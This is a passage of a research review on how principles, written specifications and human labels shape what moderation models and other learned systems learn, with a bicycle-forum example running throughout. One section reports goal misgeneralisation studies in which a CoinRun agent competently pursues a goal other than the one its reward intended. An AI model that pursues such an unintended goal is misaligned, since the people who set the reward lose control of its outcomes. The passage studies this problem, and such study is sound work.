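Companies and governments have published many sets of principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 such initiatives. Many of the principles resembled the four classic ones of medical ethics, so he asked what makes principles useful in medicine. He found that medicine has four things AI development lacked: a common aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that hold doctors to account. Even in medicine, principles seldom figure directly in clinical decisions, which rely more on institutional policies and on precedents from earlier cases.

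He objects to the principles themselves because reasonable people interpret words like "fairness" and "dignity" in conflicting ways, and the conflict stays hidden until somebody applies the word to a case. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found this pattern when they mapped the published guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but differed on what these meant and how to implement them. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on a principle does not justify the detailed requirements that people derive from it, so each step from principle to norm to requirement needs its own defence.

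"Do not demean people" would win almost any vote on the bicycle forum, but the vote wouldn't show whether members want teasing between friends removed. If the moderators then give the sentence to an interpreter, the interpreter's reading of "demean" takes on the authority of the vote, even though members voted only on a much vaguer principle.

The comparison with medicine applies less well to a forum than to the AI industry, because three moderators with the same aim can discuss a few dozen comments and build up precedents within weeks. Mittelstadt wants case studies to complement general principles, not to replace them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) partly defends principles by arguing that internal auditors can check a system against even vague ones before its release. But the auditors still have to recognise a violation.

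Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, apply the same complaint to the training of general-purpose language models. They set six criteria for an alignment target, the data from which developers derive a training objective. One is that it must be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour, and they argue that a short constitution fails this test. Its principles are vague, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which emerged from a public consultation. When several principles apply at once, nothing settles which takes priority in that context.

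Their alternative starts from specific requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot interviews people about what matters in answering her and turns each reply into a "values card", such as one about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then compare pairs of cards, and the result is a "moral graph" in which each link connects a card to one that people judged wiser in a given context. In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair.

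Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on such a graph to future work, so their trial shows that people accept this kind of target but not whether a model learns better from it. The cards are also general statements that apply to many conversations of the same kind, so the proposal amounts to writing specifications for particular contexts. On the forum, that might mean one set of considerations for replies to a beginner's first photo and another for threads among old friends.

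### Judgements on parts of an answer

Others tried to get more out of human judgements by making them more detailed. The best-known early test is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). It used a narrow model, a small language model fine-tuned to answer questions from supplied passages. As in Constitutional AI, a model that had learned from judgements (a reward model) supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. But Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark which part of an answer was wrong and how, instead of only comparing whole answers. They trained a separate reward model for each of three types of error. The first scored every clause for irrelevance or incoherence, the second scored every sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness.

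Both kinds of feedback took a worker about six minutes per question. The model trained on detailed feedback made fewer factual errors and gave more complete answers than the model trained on whole-answer preferences. When workers compared overall quality on 200 test questions, they preferred the first model's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The reward models differed more clearly. The one for completeness predicted the human comparison correctly 70.9% of the time and the one for overall preference 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. People seem to judge one stated aspect of an answer more consistently than its overall quality.

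The experiment supports pure case-by-case teaching less strongly than it first appears to. Workers often disagreed about exactly which words were at fault, so the team used clauses and sentences instead. The researchers had also written a general scheme of three error types beforehand, and they attribute the workers' better agreement to its concrete definitions. They then had to decide how much each type should count. A higher weight on relevance produced shorter answers with more factual errors, and the team could not have learned which balance to prefer from marked sentences, however many they collected.

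Wu and colleagues asked whether a model like GPT-4 could supply such detailed feedback in place of people. Developers of filters, including CoPE and Anthropic's classifiers, have since relied heavily on models for their case-by-case data.

### Moderating by precedent

A filter can also use human verdicts without first training on them. In November 2026, *Case as Judge* presented CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. CaseLaw keeps its policy in a library of decided cases. The experiments used posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators sort into four levels of risk.

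When a new post arrives, a model called NoteCap reduces it to a fixed form. It copies the six to eight most suspicious passages word for word, summarises the main claim, and records the topic and the type of expression. A second model turns this form into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. The system then finds the 16 most similar precedents. Each precedent has its own similarity threshold, which is higher for cases whose risk is only implicit. If the new post meets the threshold, the precedent counts as one vote for its label. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no precedent qualifies.

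The library held up to 40,000 cases. Under the original policy, CaseLaw averaged 84.6% precision and 83.9% recall across the four levels, compared with 77.2% and 76.6% for a fine-tuned language model. A model of the same kind that was given the policy but no examples reached about 50% on both.

The researchers then changed the policy, which altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their collection. They updated the affected precedents without changing the models. CaseLaw's precision and recall fell only to 82.9% and 82.8%, while the fine-tuned model's fell to 65.1% and 65.6%, presumably because it was still applying much of the old policy. This is good evidence that editing precedents can change a filter's behaviour without retraining, but it doesn't show that editing precedents works better than retraining on the new labels.

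The change consisted of four general rules. For example, experts exempted posts that give only legal information, and factual posts about one individual that do not generalise to a whole sex. In normal operation, moderators would search the library for cases that such a rule might affect, read them, and relabel those it covers. So the new policy began as text, which people then interpreted. The bicycle forum's moderators would have to do the same work whenever they changed a rule, but they could show a member which earlier decisions had counted against her comment.

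Precedents also need a standard of similarity, as Hart's remark about relevant respects implies, and that standard has to be general. The choice of standard made a large difference in CaseLaw's experiments. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, comparing the raw text gave a precision of 66.0% and a recall of 68.8% for safe posts, while comparing NoteCap's forms gave 85.6% and 88.0%. To train NoteCap, the team had annotated 100,000 posts with the contents of the form, though not with verdicts under the policy. The system needs no training for a new policy only because those annotations taught it which features of a post tend to matter. McDowell could accept all this, since a learned sense of similarity need not be a formula that anyone can state, but CaseLaw didn't acquire that sense from verdicts alone.

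The verdicts also relied on written rules. Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts according to a policy, and a batch passed only if agreement exceeded 95% in a double-blind check of a tenth of it. That is far above the agreement among the crowdworkers who labelled *HateXplain*, probably because the moderators shared a policy and had to redo batches that fell short. Majority labels can hide the different rules that annotators follow, but defenders of teaching by cases can answer that separate verdicts at least reveal the disagreement before the votes are combined, whereas a principle that everyone accepts can hide it indefinitely.

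The number of cases needed is a more practical obstacle. CaseLaw's average F1 was 0.64 with 1,000 precedents, 0.72 with 5,000 and 0.84 with 40,000. The library also has to be balanced: when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.69. On a forum where 3% of comments break the rule, moderators would have to read about 33,000 comments to find 1,000 violations. A large platform can do that and may have good reason to, since OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on many labels can still outperform a model given the policy.

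## The case for combining a specification with a few labels

In the third view, written policies are enough to decide most cases, and people judge individual cases only where the policies are weakest.

Moderators of a bicycle forum might write a two-page policy on demeaning remarks and have a language model apply it to last month's comments. The model will presumably get the obvious insults right, so labelling those by hand adds little. A moderator's time is better spent on cases like the member who captioned her own photo "Not bad, for a girl". The policy doesn't say whether self-mockery is allowed, so one verdict could settle dozens of similar captions. Randomly chosen comments would mostly be plainly harmless, such as talk about brake pads, and labelling them would add little. Defenders of the combined approach therefore expect a few dozen well-chosen labels to be as useful as thousands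 chosen at random.

The approach depends on finding the weak spots without already knowing the right answers. Many methods do this by comparing verdicts from several imperfect sources. Researchers worked out this idea in detail in 2016, before large language models.

### Rules that vote

Experts can often state a rule of thumb faster than they can label a thousand examples. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) lets them write such rules as short programs called labelling functions. Each function takes one item and returns 1, −1, or 0 for no verdict. On the forum, one function could return 1 (breaks the rule) for any comment containing "for a girl". Another could return 1 if three members reported the comment, and a third could return −1 if the comment quotes someone else. Each function is a crude specification that may be wrong quite often, and the functions may contradict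 each other.

Before data programming, developers typically put such rules in order and used the first verdict they gave. Ratner and colleagues instead estimate how accurate each function is. In their simplest model, function *i* votes on an item with probability β<sub>i</sub>, and when it votes, it is right with probability α<sub>i</sub>. Given the true answer, the functions vote independently. Ratner and colleagues choose the values of α and β that make the observed pattern of votes most probable, without using any true answers.

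This works because accurate rules tend to agree with each other. Suppose rules A, B and C vote on every comment. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(A and B agree) = α<sub>A</sub>α<sub>B</sub> + (1 − α<sub>A</sub>)(1 − α<sub>B</sub>)

If e = 2α − 1 stands for a rule's edge over a coin toss (0 for a coin toss, 1 for a perfect rule), this becomes

2 × P(A and B agree) − 1 = e<sub>A</sub> × e<sub>B</sub>

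If A and B agree on 74% of comments, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e<sub>A</sub>² = 0.64, so e<sub>A</sub> is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

The equation also has the solution −0.8, in which all three rules are wrong more often than right, and the agreements alone can't rule it out. Ratner and colleagues exclude it by assuming that each rule is right 80% to 90% of the time. A few human labels would also exclude it.

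The estimated accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. Suppose A flags a comment and B and C clear it. A's vote carries odds of 9 to 1, B's 4 to 1, and C's 1.5 to 1. If half of all comments break the rule, as the simple model assumes, the odds that this one does are 9 / (4 × 1.5) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%, even though a majority vote would clear it. The final classifier trains on that probability, so the comment counts as 60% a violation and 40% harmless. Because the classifier reads the whole comment, it can also learn to judge comments on which every rule abstained.

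Ratner and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure. With *m* labelling functions and a tolerance ε, it is enough to have

|S| ≥ (356 / ε²) × log(m / 3ε)

unlabelled items. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated accuracies is then at most ε. The classifier's expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a term proportional to ε, plus whatever the training procedure itself falls short by. This simplified version requires at least 2,000 functions, though a longer one covers any number. With 2,000 functions and ε = 0.05, the formula asks for about 1.35 million comments. Nobody has to label them, however, and apart from the logarithm the number grows with 1/ε², just as the number of hand labels does in ordinary training. The experts' work stays the same however many comments the method uses.

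The guarantee has three main conditions: the votes must follow the assumed model, the training procedure must come close to the best fit, and, once the votes are known, nothing else in the comment can give information about the right verdict. The third condition is hard for rules about values to meet. For example, the rule about "for a girl" votes the same way on a sneer and on a member's joke about herself, and only the rest of the thread shows which is which.

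Independence matters just as much. If three independent rules are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three labeling functions are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they are copies of one another, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Copies also distort the estimates of each function's accuracy. They agree on every comment, so a method that assumes independence will estimate that they are all perfect. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two functions are near-duplicates, or that one corrects the other's mistakes, and they prove a similar guarantee for that case. On a task of finding disease names in text, declaring such links raised F1 by 2.3 points.

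In three other tasks, such as finding statements in research papers that a gene variant causes a trait, the team had between 7 and 146 functions. Data programming beat the same functions run in a fixed order by an average of 2.34 F1 points. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) then turned the method into a general system. Its results came within an average of 3.6% of those from large hand-labelled training sets. Critics have argued, however, that clean validation labels explain much of the gain from such methods. These tasks were also mostly factual. Experts who disagree about whether a sentence links a gene to a disease can usually settle it by rereading the sentence, but rereading is less likely to settle whether a remark demeans somebody.

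### When the voters are language models

Today a forum could replace its hand-written functions with prompts. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) brought prompted language models into this framework. The central problem is still how to resolve disagreements without knowing the truth. A prompt can express "demeaning" far better than a list of phrases can, but several language models may be near copies of one another.

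*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes.

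One remedy is to combine different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding wrong answers in collections of database queries, uses labelling functions that check a query's results, its structure and whether it matches the plain-English question. These checks should be less likely to fail together than three models reading the same text. On the forum, reports from members would add a different kind of evidence, because members make different mistakes from a language model.

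### Eighty hand-written answers

People can also convey general guidance to a model by writing a few examples that follow it. In an early demonstration from 2021, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison wrote position statements on eight sensitive subjects. One statement opposed unhealthy standards of beauty and held that attractiveness is subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with the positions, in 40 to 340 words each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on the questions and answers but never showed it the position statements.

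Seventy of the questions were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects the model had handled badly at first. This is a small example of the combined approach, with the extra human effort going where an evaluation had found weaknesses.

Human raters scored how well each answer matched the positions, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than both the original models and a control group trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The largest models improved most. The models were also generalising, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its original training. If so, the 80 answers mostly indicated which of its already learned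 attitudes it should express.

The shift was real but modest, with the average rating on terrorism rising from 3.26 to 3.47 out of 5. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the fine-tuned model condemned them but added that soldiers who kill civilians are sometimes justified, a point the position statement hadn't covered. The choice of 80 examples also had little to do with values. In trial runs, features such as punctuation and answer length settled with about 60 examples, and the researchers started with 70 to be safe.

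### Labels that predict one another

If a pretrained model already contains the relevant concept, it might be able to produce the labelled examples itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed internal coherence maximisation, a method that searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For example, two of four forum comments might mock a rider's sex while the other two criticise a wheel. If the first mocking comment and both criticisms already have sensible labels, a language model can easily predict the label of the second mocking comment. If the labels are random, it can't, because no familiar concept connects them.

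The method gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = w × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Here *w* sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts by labelling a few items at random, typically eight. It then picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, fixes any contradictions and recomputes the score. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier items and correct bad initial guesses.

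Without the second part of the formula, the search could succeed by giving every item the same label, which is perfectly predictable. Comparisons prevent this, because "A is more demeaning than B" and "B is more demeaning than A" cannot both be true.

Wen and colleagues also built a test that the method was bound to fail. They declared that they preferred poems mentioning the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in its training connects the sun with good poetry. Likewise, a coherence search can't discover that the forum's moderators allow friends to tease each other, so the moderators have to write that down or label some examples.

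*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to combine a specification with a few labels. A huge number of rules can fit a few human labels. Optimizing for coherence favours the rules that are most probable under the pretrained model, which limits how much a large model can overfit the labels. This helps only to the extent that the pretrained model's probabilities suit the task.

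In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng applied the method to the values of particular groups. They gave a pretrained model a short description of a group, such as "people from Turkey", and a set of survey questions, and had it find the most coherent set of answers for that group. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions then used these answers as examples in its prompt to predict the group's views on new questions. For comparison, they also gave it the same examples with the correct labels, which for the surveys were the group's most common answers.

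| Benchmark | What the model predicts | Accuracy with coherent labels | Accuracy with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | A country's most common answer to a survey question | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | The most common answer among US Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which of two replies suits a certain style of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |

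Without any examples, the model scored 63.9% on the first benchmark and 69.5% on the second. So the coherent labels helped about as much as the human ones, even though many of the coherent labels were wrong. For example, only 72% of those for Pakistan matched the survey.

To find out why, the researchers scrambled the coherent labels into a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. They report that this lowered scores by roughly eight points on the two survey benchmarks. Their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller drop, from 71.7% to 67.0%, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. Coherent labels did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear. Errors that fit a pattern seem to do less harm than scattered ones. A forum whose three moderators each apply a different standard might therefore get less from their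 labels than each moderator's accuracy would suggest.

The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or US Independents, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained too little text, or unrepresentative text, from some populations. Independents may pose a different problem, because people who belong to neither party do not necessarily share a coherent set of opinions.

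All of this tests whether a model can predict a group's opinions, but alignment requires more. A model can predict what most Republicans think without acting on it, and the most common opinion in a country may be unfair to a minority there. Similarly, if a forum's moderators wrote their policy partly to protect the few women on the forum, a filter that predicted what most members find demeaning could still violate that policy.

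A coherence search can also settle on the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods that use no labels for the task itself. When the task was to identify sexually explicit news comments, most methods sorted the comments by toxicity at least as much as by explicitness. A relative of the coherence search that needs less compute avoided that mistake. But when the task was to identify factually correct political statements, it sorted them by political leaning, as nearly all the other methods did. A forum that wants to remove demeaning remarks and keep ordinary swearing could have the same problem. A few labels on polite sneers and friendly swearing would at least expose the mistake.

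### Choosing which cases to ask about

Coherence maximisation also indicates where human labels might help most. If the other labels hardly predict an item's label, the model's understanding of the group is incomplete or inconsistent there. Mahbub and colleagues used this for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries with the lowest accuracy. In each of four rounds of testing, they supplied the correct answer to the least predictable question and ran the search again with that answer fixed.

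| How they chose the four questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least predictable from the other labels | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Lowest confidence of the model that makes the predictions | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| At random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

For Nigeria, four labels raised accuracy by more than thirty points. That is a large gain from so few labels, but it comes from one country and a single fixed random seed, so the true gain may well be smaller. Each label was also the most common answer in a national survey, which takes far more work to obtain than one moderator's verdict.

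Chakrabarti and colleagues' binocular labelling, in which people review only the items that get different verdicts under two wordings of a policy, follows the same principle. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, applied the principle to advertisements at Google. A language model first labels a large set of ads from a prompt that defines, say, clickbait. The system groups similar ads and looks for places where those labelled "clickbait" overlap with those labelled "benign". It then sends experts pairs of similar ads with different labels. Some of the experts' verdicts are used for training and the rest for testing, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

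On two tasks, Krause and Chang compared a 3.25-billion-parameter model trained on 250 to 450 expert labels with the same model trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Switching to expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, so the approach seems to need a reasonably capable model.

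The comparison changes two things, because the few labels were on better-chosen examples and came from better labellers. The experts agreed with each other at about 0.8, while the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts' at 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang report that labels need an agreement above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Three forum moderators might agree that closely about threats, but probably not about jokes.

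*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, examined how many labels a model needs when it has the policy in its prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce labelled answers, while reinforcement learning has it try several answers to each case and reinforces those that earn a higher reward, for instance by matching the expert's label. Across three moderation tasks, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Needing fewer labels matters because new expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce only a few hundred labels a week.

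The team reduced the number further by having a model answer each of 677 training cases six times and finding the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the 566 cases that the model always got right. (The reported group sizes add up to more than 677, so the exact counts are unreliable.) The experts had already labelled every case in this experiment, but finding disagreements requires no labels. A forum could run the same check first and ask its moderators only about the comments on which the filter's answers differ.

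This system had other guidance besides a few hundred verdicts. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it went almost straight to an answer. The team then added rewards for format, for length and for reasoning that met a written rubric, usually with another language model as the judge. On one task, adding the length and rubric rewards raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The rubric is itself a specification, so the result supports combining a specification with labels more than using labels alone. But the study varied the labels and rewards while keeping the policy in the prompt, so it doesn't separate the policy's contribution from the skill the model already had.

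Every method of this kind relies on doubt or disagreement to find the model's mistakes. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were about as confident about contested political claims as about arithmetic, so confidence may not reveal mistakes on questions of value. Adding a second model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that scored work against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model built for such decisions. If the forum's filter and its backup both confidently classify "not bad, for a girl" as a compliment, neither will send the comment to the moderator. To catch that error, the moderator also has to check some comments that the filter classifies with high confidence.

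## The case that neither labels nor specifications settle what a model learns

Suppose the moderators also check the filter's confident verdicts on 500 of last month's comments, and the filter gets every one right. They still may not know what rule it has learned. If every comment they removed last month mocked a woman, and no harmless comment mentioned women, a filter that removes put-downs and a filter that removes any mention of women would agree on all 500. They would disagree on a comment congratulating Ana on passing her mechanics' exam, which only the second filter would remove.

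Many different rules can fit the same labels, and some researchers think the same is true of written guidance. When a teacher model turns a policy into training comments, the student learns only from those comments, so it is in the same position as a model trained on human labels. A filter that reads the policy directly learned the meaning of "demean" from a far larger collection of text, but that collection was also finite. On this view, labels and policies both rule out many bad filters, but not enough of them. How the filter treats a new kind of comment depends on which of the remaining rules it happened to learn in training.

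### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over the others, so it returns an arbitrary one.

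They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data itself favors a bad rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and one lesion classifier came to rely heavily on the ink. The marks may carry information that the rest of the photo lacks, so the most accurate model on that data has to use them, and retraining would reproduce the fault. When a task is underspecified, a sound rule fits the training data as well as a bad one, and training may find either.

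D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting weights. They then compared the copies on stress tests. One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photos. On ordinary test photos the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On photos of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed 51% of the time, compared with 25% on ordinary photos of the same kinds of object.

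The team found similar differences in models closer to real use. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seed relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. This is probably the most worrying result for the forum, because two equally accurate filters trained on the same labels could differ in how much the word "girl" counts against a comment, and moderators who train only one filter would never see the difference.

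### An agent that ignored the coin

A reward can also be coarse guidance. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The designers state that rule once, and nobody judges individual moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels of this game. The agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles, and the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

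Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed. They argue that this might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one. In the game, getting the coin and going right earned the same points during training, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

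Their other experiments show different ways for two goals to coincide. In one, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then had the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape. It is hard to call this a mistake, since a person who had seen only yellow lines might also be unsure which object was right.

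Success rates can hide the problem in CoinRun, because coins often lie on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze, an agent that had learned to run to the corner that held its reward kept favouring that corner until the reward had appeared over quite a large area.

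An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent consult a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong. Its internal state did not appear to represent the coin, so a misplaced coin was unlikely to make it uncertain. A forum filter that had never learned to distinguish mockery from congratulation would have the same trouble deciding when to consult a moderator.

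These experiments show that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal. They don't show that a correct written description of the goal would also fail, because the agent saw only the game's images and score, and nobody told it in words that the coin mattered.

### One sentence about birds

Researchers have used an image dataset called Waterbirds to test what a written sentence adds to labels. Each image shows a bird cut from a photograph and pasted onto a new background, and the classifier has to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, such as a forest for a landbird or the ocean for a waterbird. In a harder version, all of them do. The labels in that version are all correct, but they fit "what kind of bird is this?" and "is this land or water?" equally well. The background is a misleading feature, one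 that predicts the right answer in training but not in use.

In the test set, half of the images of each kind of bird have the wrong background. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The worst group is usually waterbirds on land.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALS, a method for telling a classifier what the task is about. For Waterbirds, the human guidance was essentially one phrase in two wordings, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and it didn't describe either kind of bird or mention backgrounds.

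The interpreter is CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images to score how well a text matches a picture. For each training image, a standard technique traces which areas raised the score for "a photo of a bird" and produces a coarse seven-by-seven map with values from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). GALS averages the maps for the two wordings and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

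The classifier then trains on the images and labels as usual, with an extra term in its loss:

total loss = loss on the labels + λ × (sum over pixels of |sensitivity to the pixel| × (1 − map value)), averaged over the images

The classifier's sensitivity to a pixel is how much its output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Relying on a pixel with a map value of 1 adds no penalty, while relying on one with a value of 0 incurs the full penalty. The phrase becomes a constraint on training without anyone having to translate it into a formula by hand, because CLIP interprets it for each image. After training, the classifier runs without CLIP.

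| Worst-group accuracy | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of training backgrounds match | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| All training backgrounds match | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The phrase helped most where the labels were most ambiguous. Random guessing would score 50%, so the plain classifier's 34.3% suggests that it mostly followed the background. GALS did much better, but its 56.7% is still only a little above chance, so the phrase reduced the reliance on the background without eliminating it. CLIP itself scored only 43.5% on the worst group when classifying the birds by name, but it could still roughly locate the bird in the image, which the labels did not do.

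Petryk and colleagues also kept the same training images and labels but changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape", then tested how well the classifier identified the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for a classifier trained without any phrase. The same labels produced a better bird classifier or a better background classifier depending on the phrase, which is good evidence that a specification can help determine which rule a model learns when several fit the labels equally well.

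However, the classifier was also guided by labels on separate validation images, about half of which showed birds on the wrong background. It never trained on these images, but the researchers used its accuracy on them to choose settings such as λ, which controls how strongly the phrase influences training.

GALS also works only if the misleading feature occupies different pixels from the relevant one. Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when race is the misleading feature. Both are visible in the same face, so directing the classifier's attention to the face doesn't separate them. Similarly, the word "girl" reveals the insult in "Not bad, for a girl", but a bad filter would overreact to that same word. Highlighting it would not determine whether the filter learns to flag the sneer or any mention of women.

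Later methods have done far better on the hard version of Waterbirds, though none of the best results relies on a written sentence. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) used 124 pairs of images, each showing the same bird on two backgrounds. Training corrects the classifier whenever it treats the two images differently, and this correction takes priority over learning the labels if the classifier predicts different classes for the two images in too many pairs. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.3% with all 124 pairs and to 83.9% with only 40.

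Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, instead changed the pretrained model before training a classifier on the task. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged CLIP's internal representations of the images, which largely cancelled out the effects of the backgrounds. They then trained CLIP to produce that average whatever the background. A simple classifier on top of the adjusted model reached 91.8%, compared with 24.5% on the original.

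| Method, with all training backgrounds matching | Guidance beyond the labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Petryk and colleagues | A phrase that names the subject | 56.7% |
| Surner and colleagues | 124 pairs with swapped backgrounds | 86.3% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | Cut-out objects on random backgrounds | 91.8% |

The underlying models differ, so the table is only a rough comparison. The kind of knowledge people had to supply matters more. Someone who writes "a photo of a bird" only needs to know the subject of the task, while someone who swaps backgrounds has to know in advance that the background is the problem. Software can do much of the work after that, but a person still has to choose to vary the backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for instance, uses a detector to separate objects from backgrounds and a generator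 to fill the gaps, then recombines the objects and backgrounds at random.

Swaps are also harder when features are entangled. Surner and colleagues tried their method on recognising blond hair in celebrity photos, with gender as the misleading feature. An image editor changed each person's apparent gender, but the edits inevitably altered other details. With 1,208 pairs of original and edited photos, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, well short of the 92.3% that another method achieved with gender labels. A forum that swaps "girl" for "boy" would face a similar difficulty, because changing "not bad, for a girl" to "not bad, for a boy" alters more than the gender mentioned.

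### Narrow training with wide effects

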